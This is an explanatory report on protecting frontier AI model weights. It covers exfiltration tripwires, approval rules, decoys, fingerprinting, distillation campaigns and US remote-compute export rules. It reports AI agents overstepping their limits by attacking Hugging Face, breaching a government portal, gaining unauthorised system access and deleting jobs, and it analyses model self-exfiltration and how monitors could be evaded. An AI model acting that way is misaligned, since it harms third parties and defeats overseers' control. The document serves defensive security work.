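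Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the fullest public account of such a limit in use. The company introduced the limit in May 2025 with its ASL-3 security standard, and called it preliminary and more experimental than its other measures, most of which are ordinary good practice. It hoped eventually to set the rate so low that even an attacker who had taken over much of its network would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. An early benefit was that Anthropic had to work out what data was leaving its systems, and why, before it could set any limit.

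Anthropic has not published the rate, which makes sense for a tripwire but means that outsiders can't do the calculation above for its models. Other developers are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's promise to make stealing weights "extremely difficult" for non-state actors, and gives its policy 0 per cent for quantitative containment thresholds. An auditor could check compliance with a figure such as 10 megabits a second more easily than with a promise like that.

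Anthropic has since gone further. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a company-wide security effort that began in early April 2026 included setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. An attempt to open an unapproved connection can then trigger an alarm however little data is involved, so small files get some protection too. The list of exceptions becomes the weak point. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a 2024 paper on standards for general-purpose AI, suggested enforcing limits in the hardware of a data centre's network connections, which would presumably hold up better if an attacker controlled the software.

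### Where to put the limit

A limit on total outgoing traffic would be almost useless for detecting the theft of weights from a popular AI service, because the service legitimately sends out so much data. A token, the unit of text a language model produces at each step, takes up roughly four bytes in English. A service that sends a trillion tokens a day therefore sends about four terabytes of text, twice the size of a two-terabyte weights file. A thief taking 50 gigabytes a day would add 1.25 per cent to that, and demand probably varies by much more between weekdays and weekends.

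Customers never need anything from a store that holds only weights. If the store normally sends nothing outside the protected network, a 50-gigabyte transfer is easy to notice immediately. It must still send complete copies to the company's own servers whenever a new model goes into service, so the limit on outgoing data should apply at the edge of the protected network, and internal copies should require approval and logging.

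Servers that answer customers are difficult to protect because they hold the weights and must also exchange data with the outside world. A limit for each server works better than one for the whole service. If one running copy of the model produces 10,000 tokens a second across all its users, it sends out about 3.5 gigabytes of text a day. Sending two terabytes at that rate would take around 580 days. With a cap at twice the normal flow, a single compromised server would still need about 290 days, but the cap would do much less against an attacker who controlled hundreds of servers.

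*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that a server's answers came from the model, which would limit how much else a compromised server could send. According to Anthropic's safety roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, the company has since built a related prototype that runs on live traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began to sign all its internal token traffic cryptographically, and this caught one very rare, harmless fault. That is little evidence of how well the system would work against someone trying to evade it.

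The limit could in principle be zero. An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside, and Anthropic thought in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on one. By May 2026, after early discussions, the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. It has since run workloads in prototype isolated environments to see how much they reduce productivity, and it plans to put some of the systems that answer queries into isolated environments soon. It put less work into the matching physical security, which matters because a portable drive is the obvious way to carry weights across an air gap. A public service also can't be completely isolated, because its answers have to reach customers.

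### Two approvals and a record of every read

Anthropic's two-person rule requires an employee who needs the weights to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attempt to access the weights without authorisation is cause for alarm, as is any read of the files that doesn't match an open permission.

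The two-person rule protects better against stolen accounts than against dishonest staff. Anthropic's definition of a "sophisticated insider" includes anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, and ASL-3 leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope. The standard therefore doesn't claim to stop anyone who can make a request under the rule. The rule surely makes theft harder for these people, because they would need to fool or recruit a colleague, but Anthropic does not rely on it to stop them.

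The other uncertainty is how carefully the second person looks. I know of no published test of approvals for weight access, but evidence from a related task is discouraging.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes how staff review the commands that its coding agents want to run. The review looked weak even against simple attempts to make a command seem relevant, probably because almost every command that reviewers check is harmless and they stop paying attention. Requests for weights are rarer and more serious, so approvers may well be more careful with them. But an approver who has seen two hundred good requests and no bad ones could stop paying attention for the same reason.

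Other controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen login. Anthropic makes privileged cloud accounts authenticate again every hour. In an hour a thief could send 450 gigabytes at a gigabit a second, or 4.5 gigabytes at 10 megabits a second, so short sessions help much more when traffic is also tightly limited. The company rejects requests from unapproved devices and network locations, and in 2026 it cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access. That cut also makes the log more useful, because reads from accounts with standing access can't be matched to individual requests.

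Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a dedicated team at the company that continuously monitors who has access to which parts of the model infrastructure and how they use it. The team looks for anomalies and for access it could remove.

A log of weight reads should be complete, because a theft may involve only one read. Companies often sample other kinds of records to save money, which works tolerably for behaviour that repeats. Checking 0.2 per cent of transcripts gives about an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one of a thousand bad ones, but only a 0.2 per cent chance of finding one that occurs only once. Weight reads should be few enough to record them all.

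Records also have gaps that nobody notices until something breaks. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of that document, describes agents that an employee set to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither the agents nor the employee's AI use was monitored. The company found out because one agent deleted a large number of jobs, and copying a file would not have caused that kind of damage. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake about which jobs were its own but has no record to confirm it.

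In a separate lapse from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting that switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for outside contractors also switched off the record of what the filters would have flagged. Because no alarms appeared, it looked as if nothing was wrong. A developer can guard against this by deliberately setting off its own tripwires, for example by reading a dummy file without approval every week, and treating a missing alarm as a fault.

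### Decoy files

A decoy is a file that looks like model weights but that nobody has a reason to open, so almost any read of it is suspicious. Decoys therefore produce far fewer false alarms than searching through millions of innocent transfers. Most of the remaining false alarms would come from backup and indexing software, which the developer can identify in advance.

Decoy files work against intruders who don't know which file is real. If a store holds one real file and nine decoys, an intruder who opens files in random order has a 90 per cent chance of setting off an alarm before reaching the real one. An engineer who uses the real file every day would go straight to it. Decoys only partly complement the two-person rule, because both work best against outsiders with stolen logins and worst against trusted staff.

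Anthropic includes "deception technology such as honeypots" among its monitoring measures. A honeypot is a decoy system or file meant to attract intruders. The company does not say what its honeypots imitate, which is reasonable to keep secret, or whether they have ever caught anyone.

### Alerts on staff behaviour

An alert on behaviour compares what someone does with what they, or people in similar jobs, normally do. A researcher who has never used the weight store would set one off by requesting access three times in a weekend, even if the reason was a deadline. These alerts can go off before any copying starts, which none of the other tripwires does reliably. However, a weekend of unusual activity is weak evidence of theft, and a false accusation harms the employee and morale.

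Anthropic plans to expand this kind of monitoring greatly. By 1 January 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI systems to analyse them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

Anthropic's existing monitoring of coding agents gives an idea of the workload. In February 2026 an AI supervisor checked at least 10 per cent of the code edits and commands for over 90 per cent of employees and flagged around 10,000 cases a week. A second model removed common false alarms, other software summarised the rest, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts. By August about 50 were sent for human review. The supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 artificial attacks in one test and 98 per cent of 46 in another. However, Anthropic had not tested the filter that came after the supervisor, so these figures don't show how many attacks would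 have reached a person.

### Recognising a model after it has left

The two leaks that RAND cited, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's "Miqu" in early 2024, became known without a tripwire because the files appeared in public. A developer can compare the weights in a public file with its own.

A stolen model is harder to identify when it is offered as a service, because the developer can see only its answers. A fingerprint is a pattern in those answers distinctive enough to identify the model. For instance, a developer could train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret questions and later ask a suspicious service those questions.

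Suppose there are ten such questions and an unrelated model has a 10 per cent chance of matching each answer. If the matches are independent, an unrelated model would match seven or more about once in 110,000 tries. That would be strong evidence if the developer tested only one suspect, but if it screened 10,000 unrelated services, it would have about a 9 per cent chance of at least one false match, so it would want further evidence before accusing anybody. Even a true match would not prove that weights were stolen, because the service might be reselling access through a legitimate account or running a model trained on the original's answers.

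A developer could give each partner a copy of the weights with a different fingerprint, so the fingerprint in a leaked copy would point to the partner it came from. This matters because many copies are outside the developer's own network. Anthropic's traffic limit, for example, can't cover the machines of the cloud companies that host its models. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, but relies on them to notice a leak.

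A fingerprint will not reveal a theft if a state keeps the stolen model on a closed network. It is mainly useful as evidence for penalties and as a sign to the developer that its other tripwires failed.

### How long discovery takes

The value of a traffic limit depends on $T$, the time a developer takes to notice and respond. Developers publish little about $T$, but some incidents from 2026 give a rough idea of it. In three of them, a developer's own agents or contractors accessed systems they shouldn't have, and the developer found out late.

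OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. In August OpenAI learned that its agents had also intruded into an Australian government portal on 18 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors used a flaw in a vendor's platform to access Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. An outside tip alerted Anthropic in April.

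| Incident | Time before the developer knew | Data that 10 megabits a second could carry in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 9 days from its start | about 1 terabyte |
| Contractors' use of Mythos Preview | roughly 2 weeks | about 1.5 terabytes |
| Australian government portal | at least 44 days | at least 4.8 terabytes |

The last column only compares the delays with the traffic limits. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did not copy out their own weights, and the contractors took no weights. Developers presumably also watch their weight stores more closely than they watched these systems. Still, a limit of 50 gigabytes a day would let out two terabytes in 40 days, so it would be too high if discovery took as long as it did with the Australian portal.

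Anthropic closed the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of the delay was in noticing. It was also slow to notice intrusions by its own agents. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which it had looked for only after OpenAI's disclosure that month. It did not report any movement of weights. In these cases a victim, a tipster or a competitor's disclosure alerted the developer, when a tripwire should have done so.

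### A model that copies itself out

Anthropic's February risk report lists "self-exfiltration", in which an AI agent sends out its own weights, as one of eight routes to serious harm. The physical tripwires work on an agent as they do on a person. Sending two terabytes at 10 megabits a second takes either of them 18.5 days, and opening a decoy sets off the same alarm. Two-person approval should also work against an agent, as long as no agent can act as the second person.

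Access is already a live question. In April 2026 Anthropic's alignment risk update acknowledged that Mythos Preview was "occasionally granted relatively sensitive internal access". The update also makes an argument for why reviewing transcripts afterwards would probably catch a model that was trying to cause serious harm. If the model has $n$ good opportunities and attacks at each with probability $p$, the chance that it attacks exactly once is

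$$np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

If a model independently attacks with probability $p$ at each of $n$ opportunities, the chance that it attacks exactly once is highest when $p = 1/n$. Even then, the chance is only 44 per cent for three opportunities and about 37 per cent for many. More often the model would attack never or more than once, and repeated attacks give the monitor more chances to catch it.

The argument is reasonable for damage that people can repair, but it is weaker for weights, because a model that copies itself out has to succeed only once. Anthropic accepts that reviewing actions afterwards is unsuitable when they cannot be undone. Its newer measures respond faster. After the July incidents, it deployed a classifier that detects when a model under evaluation aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and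 alerts a human. Anthropic modified the classifier for training environments to avoid encouraging the model to evade it. A tripwire for human thieves doesn't have this problem in the same form.

A copied model would also need computers outside the developer's control to run on. Tests by Britain's AISI in July provide indirect evidence about whether it could get them. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with their usual safeguards reduced and internet access deliberately allowed. According to rud.is, models took unprompted actions against real targets in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. None of the runs tested whether a model could copy itself, and breaking into a computer is easier than keeping a few dozen AI chips running unnoticed. But the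 results make it harder to assume that an agent would be helpless once it was outside the developer's control.

Claude models do much of the monitoring of Anthropic's agents and may share those agents' blind spots. A cap on a network connection doesn't depend on any model's judgement, so it is a useful second check on the agents.

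## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

A company that can't get a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Researchers call the model that gives the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student.

### How distillation works

The distiller writes questions that exercise the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty computer code. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers, discards the poor ones and trains the student on the rest. Suppose that $x$ is a question and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce

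$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. $L$ falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The calculation uses the teacher's text but not its weights, and the distiller no longer needs access to the teacher after saving its answers.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, gives a small example. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated these with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

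A teacher model can also grade the student model's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria. DeepSeek could then use the grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the ones that score well. Other distillers collect tens of thousands of tasks from the teacher for the student to practise on.

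Distillation is mostly uncontroversial. AI developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The Chinese government encourages the technique as a way to bring AI into factories, although its documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict customers' use of model answers to train competing models.

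None of the tripwires around a weight store would detect this kind of copying. Nobody opens the weights file, so there is no unapproved read to log, and the answers leave through the same connection as every other customer's. If the 10,750 examples in the Shanghai project averaged 1,000 tokens each, they came to about 43 megabytes of text, compared with two terabytes for the weights file discussed earlier.

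### How a distilled model differs from a stolen one

Stealing a model's weights captures everything the model can do, including skills the thief hasn't thought to look for, whereas distillation captures only what the distiller's questions bring out and the student model can learn. The White House acknowledged in an April memo that distilled copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, though it otherwise took a severe view of distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

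The distiller also needs a good student model to start with. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, expects measures against distillation to affect mainly post-training, which refines how a model does particular tasks. Pretraining, which builds the model's basic abilities, still takes a great deal of computing power, but someone who steals a finished model can skip both stages.

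The two copies also differ in their safeguards. A stolen model still has its training to refuse dangerous requests, which the thief has to remove. A distilled model is unlikely to have that training, as Anthropic points out, because a distiller has little reason to collect refusals. But if the teacher model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the distiller gets no such explanations to train on. Refusals protect less against hacking, because skill at ordinary programming probably carries over to it.

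A distiller has an advantage over a thief when a developer releases a new model, because the thief would have to break in again to get it. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign that it attributed to the Chinese company MiniMax, the accounts involved moved nearly half their traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Public evidence on how much ability distillation transfers is indirect and disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work replied that it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Moonshot has said that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from architectural changes, not distillation. The earlier comparison of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with Grok 4, which took far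 more training compute, fits either account.

Delays at companies that lose access to the teacher model would be better evidence, and there is a little of it. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but did not. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person who attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation. But on 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches models three or four times its size because of a new design. If this is true, the company can still make progress by other means.

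### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running distillation campaigns through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It gave separate figures for each company.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that would pass Chinese censorship | Request data that led to particular researchers |
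| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It didn't publish the underlying data, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reports that the three companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack on its Gemini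 model that used 100,000 queries.

Anthropic made a larger accusation on 10 June, in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Alibaba did not immediately comment.

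The US government added its own accusation on 8 September, when the NSA, the main US signals-intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' judgment that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. This judgment goes further than the evidence on delays supports, and it conflicts with what people close to the Chinese developers told Reuters.

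China's embassy in Washington had already called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Chinese officials were milder in private. At a meeting with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific.

Another reply is that American developers are in a poor position to complain, since they trained their own models on books, articles and code whose authors had not agreed to it. Fortune (2026) raised this double standard when Anthropic made its first accusations. The comparison has some force as a point about fairness, but it doesn't settle whether distillation is dangerous, because how American developers got their training data doesn't affect who ends up with a model that can write attack code.

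### What a tripwire could count

The simplest tripwire is a limit on queries per account. The campaign in the June letter averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days, but only about 26 a day per account. A programmer who uses Claude for work could easily send more than that in a morning. An honest company with 5,000 programmers who each send 200 requests a day would make a million requests a day, well above the daily average for the whole campaign. A low limit would therefore flag the honest company's programmers, while the distiller could avoid it by opening more accounts.

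A limit on volume also misses small campaigns. At the June campaign's rate, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have taken less than six hours. The Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers.

Counting linked accounts works better. Anthropic noticed that the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. But the employees of a large customer also share a payment method and work the same hours. A developer can tell the two apart by asking who the customer is, since an honest company can usually show that the accounts belong to its staff.

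Identity checks, however, are easier to evade than they sound. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a market of "transfer stations", servers outside China that pass Chinese users' requests to American models under other people's accounts. Suppliers provide foreign phone numbers and payment cards, and some produce fake identity documents. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking selected users for photo identification and a live selfie, but agents can get around even this by recruiting people in poorer countries to complete the check. A transfer station can replace a banned account within hours.

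The third possibility is to look at the prompts. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic also looks for requests that make the model write out its reasoning step by step. An insurer that summarises a million claims with one template would send equally repetitive prompts, but they would be about its own claims and of little use for training a general model. Prompt patterns are therefore the most informative of the three, though judging what a question would be useful for is partly guesswork.

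All three work poorly against a company that buys logs. A transfer station can keep every question and answer that passes through it. Many of its customers are students, hobbyists and working programmers with no interest in distillation, and their conversations include real problems with solutions that a person has checked. An AI developer could buy these logs without sending a query. Qian reports that people in Chinese developer communities say this happens, but that systematic sale remains unverified.

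| What the tripwire counts | Distillation campaign | Large honest customer | Buyer of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per account | Misses it if there are enough accounts | Often flags it | Misses it |
| Linked accounts | Works if the accounts share payments or timing | Flags it until it proves who it is | May find the transfer station, but not the buyer |
| Patterns of prompts | Works on narrow, repeated prompts | Flags some bulk jobs | Misses it, because the questions are genuine |

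Qian cites an audit of 17 transfer stations by a German research centre, which found that many secretly substituted weaker models for the ones they advertised. Access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37 per cent on a medical test on which the real model scored almost 84 per cent. A company that bought logs from such a service might be training its student model on answers from a weaker model than it had paid for.

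False alarms matter less here than with weight theft, because distillation is much more common. Suppose that 25,000 of a developer's 5 million accounts are fraudulent, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and about 50,000 honest ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be correct. In the earlier example of a search for one stolen weights file a year, less than 0.003 per cent of alarms were correct. The developer can also respond mildly, by asking a flagged customer for more identification or slowing its service, and can undo that the same day if it made a mistake.

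Some defences work even when the developer can't tell which users are distilling its model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which some had done to extract the model's reasoning. Measures like this should also make logs less valuable, since a log can't contain reasoning the user never saw. They may inconvenience honest customers who want to see how the model reached an answer.

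If one developer defends itself well against distillation, the distillers may turn to other developers' models. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Developers would therefore do better to share what they know about suspicious accounts. Anthropic says that it already shares technical indicators with other labs and cloud companies, but in its June letter it asked Congress to clarify that antitrust law permits such cooperation (RANE, 2026).

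### What Washington has done

The first formal response was a memo that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent to the heads of federal agencies on 23 April. He accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo created no new prohibition, but Kratsios promised to share information with American companies, help them develop good defensive practices and explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, mocked the last of these as a commitment to explore measures, not to take any.

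The main proposal in the House of Representatives is H.R. 8283, which *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) calls the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November.

The US has so far only threatened sanctions. On 23 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and designations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. According to Uren, the department had been due to add more than 100 Chinese companies to the list in June, including DeepSeek, but the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. By mid-October the department had listed nobody over distillation.

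Listing a company would probably do more to restrict its access to chips than its ability to query models. Kevin Wolf, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Fortune in June that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model". Most of the lawyers who examined that month's order to Anthropic agreed. The government's most consequential step so far may be the November rule on remote access. It does not mention distillation as its target, but it makes it harder for Chinese developers to get the computing power they need to train a student model.

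Uren argued in July that American efforts to disrupt the market for access would have little effect, because the market is profitable and adapts quickly. The reported delay at Z.AI is some evidence against this, although it resulted from the companies' own defences rather than government action.

### A transfer or a breach of contract

Distillation is not an unauthorised transfer as defined earlier, because it transfers neither weights nor compute. The argument for widening the definition is that guarding weights is meant to keep dangerous abilities from certain people, and distillation can also give those people such abilities. Like stolen weights, abilities copied into a student model cannot be recalled, and if the distiller publishes the model, they become available to everyone. Distillation may also weaken chip controls by letting developers achieve more with the chips they have. Contract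 law seems a weak remedy. Anthropic can close an account for breaking its terms, but a lawsuit would require it to identify who was behind a false name and then collect damages from a company in China.

The first argument for leaving distillation to contracts is that the offence would be hard to define. Training on another model's answers is not illegal in itself, and a student who fine-tunes a small model on 5,000 of them does the same thing as a company that uses 13 million. Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, according to Reuters. A broad ban would also give the largest AI companies legal power over what customers do with text they have paid for, including whether they can use it to build competing products. Those companies are the main source of evidence for the harm and would also gain the most from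 a ban.

Both sides have a point, and a narrower rule could meet most of their concerns. American officials have emphasised concealment and scale more than the training itself. A law could therefore make it an offence to obtain access under a false identity in order to collect answers for training, and leave openly declared distillation to the contract between the two companies. Investigators can establish that an account was false, but not how much of a student model's ability came from its teacher. To reach companies that buy logs, the law would also have to cover knowingly buying answers that someone else obtained by fraud, much as laws against handling stolen goods cover the buyer.

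Such a rule would still work poorly as a red line of the kind that applies to weights. A single unregistered copy of the weights violates that red line, but a distiller gains almost nothing from one fraudulently obtained answer, and any limit on the number of answers would raise the same problem as the 757th chip. For abilities dangerous enough to justify a red line, refusing to give the dangerous answers to unverified customers would protect against both distillers and ordinary criminals.

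## How much computing power is too much to transfer

A company that copies another model's abilities still needs chips to train the student model. Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted how many advanced American chips Chinese companies can rent abroad. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

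The rule requires a licence when a data centre outside the United States gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A company is restricted if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is therefore restricted. About two dozen countries are under such an embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

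### Who needs a licence

BIS regulates the rental of computing power by regulating the hardware. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more computing power than the threshold to restricted companies. The operator of a centre that imported its chips lawfully also needs a licence if it later takes on a large Chinese customer. BIS treats this change of use as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same building with the same operator, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains.

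A supplier counts as knowing of a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of one. BIS expects the supplier to obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, because it could otherwise avoid knowing by not asking. If the centre can't or won't provide these details, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A supplier that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient in writing that a later change of use may require one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

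The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) set a precedent for these checks. It made licences conditional on the final recipient screening its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule extends similar checks to chip sales to foreign data centres generally.

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones. Centres are linked if physical or digital connections let them work as a unit by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating restricted customers' computing from everyone else's.

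A second, older control covers chips exported "for" a restricted company. BIS now interprets this to include chips exported to any data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of total compute. This control has no 12 million threshold, so it can apply to a small centre that the new control does not cover.

BIS makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network, because it reasons that these do not pose the same threat. The exception covers only systems that do nothing else, and it excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much compute it gets and what checks the supplier made. But the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model with no change in their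 TPP, so an inspector would need evidence of what they were running.

BIS separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to National Law Review (2026), the reports must name the parties and their ultimate parents and give the product, TPP, quantity and date. The exemption doesn't apply to the remote-access control, so an American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia without a licence but needs one to rent a Chinese customer chips totalling more than 12 million TPP.

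Some examples show where the requirements begin and end.

| Arrangement | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A centre in Germany rents 758 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes |
| A small centre rents 100 H100s, 60 per cent of its compute, to a Chinese company | Apparently yes, under the older control as BIS interprets it |
| A large centre rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies | Unclear, because the rule doesn't settle whether to add them together |
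| A centre in Virginia rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No, because nobody has exported the chips |
| A supplier sends H100s to a Malaysian company for its own use | Yes |

The Virginia case is a large gap if the purpose is to keep Chinese companies from using the chips. It is a smaller gap in supervision, because American authorities can more easily inspect a centre on their own territory or order it to cut off a customer.

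### What 12 million TPP can do

The number of chips below the threshold depends on the model. National Law Review works out the following counts from approximate TPP figures.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
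| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by industry standards. It would draw just under a megawatt at the rate of power consumption of the Amazon cluster described earlier, whereas in May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

Suppose that a customer has exactly 12 million TPP for 90 days, trains a model with 16-bit arithmetic and keeps the chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so the total is

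$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000 \times 10^{12}}{16} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, more than 200 times as much. Using 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed, would still leave a gap of more than 100 times. The following table shows how long several tasks would take at the threshold, again at 16 bits and 40 per cent of peak. The fine-tuning figure uses the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

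| Task | FLOP | Time at 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Train Grok 4 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 53 years |
| Train GPT-5 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 7 years |
| Train GPT-4 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 2.2 years |
| Train Kimi K2.5 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 7 months |
| Fine-tune a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | About half an hour |

The threshold could be far higher if the aim were only to stop the largest training runs. Training Grok 4 in 90 days would take about 162,000 H100s, or 2.6 billion TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule's allowances were also much larger than the threshold. The rule let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and it gave many countries a quota of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

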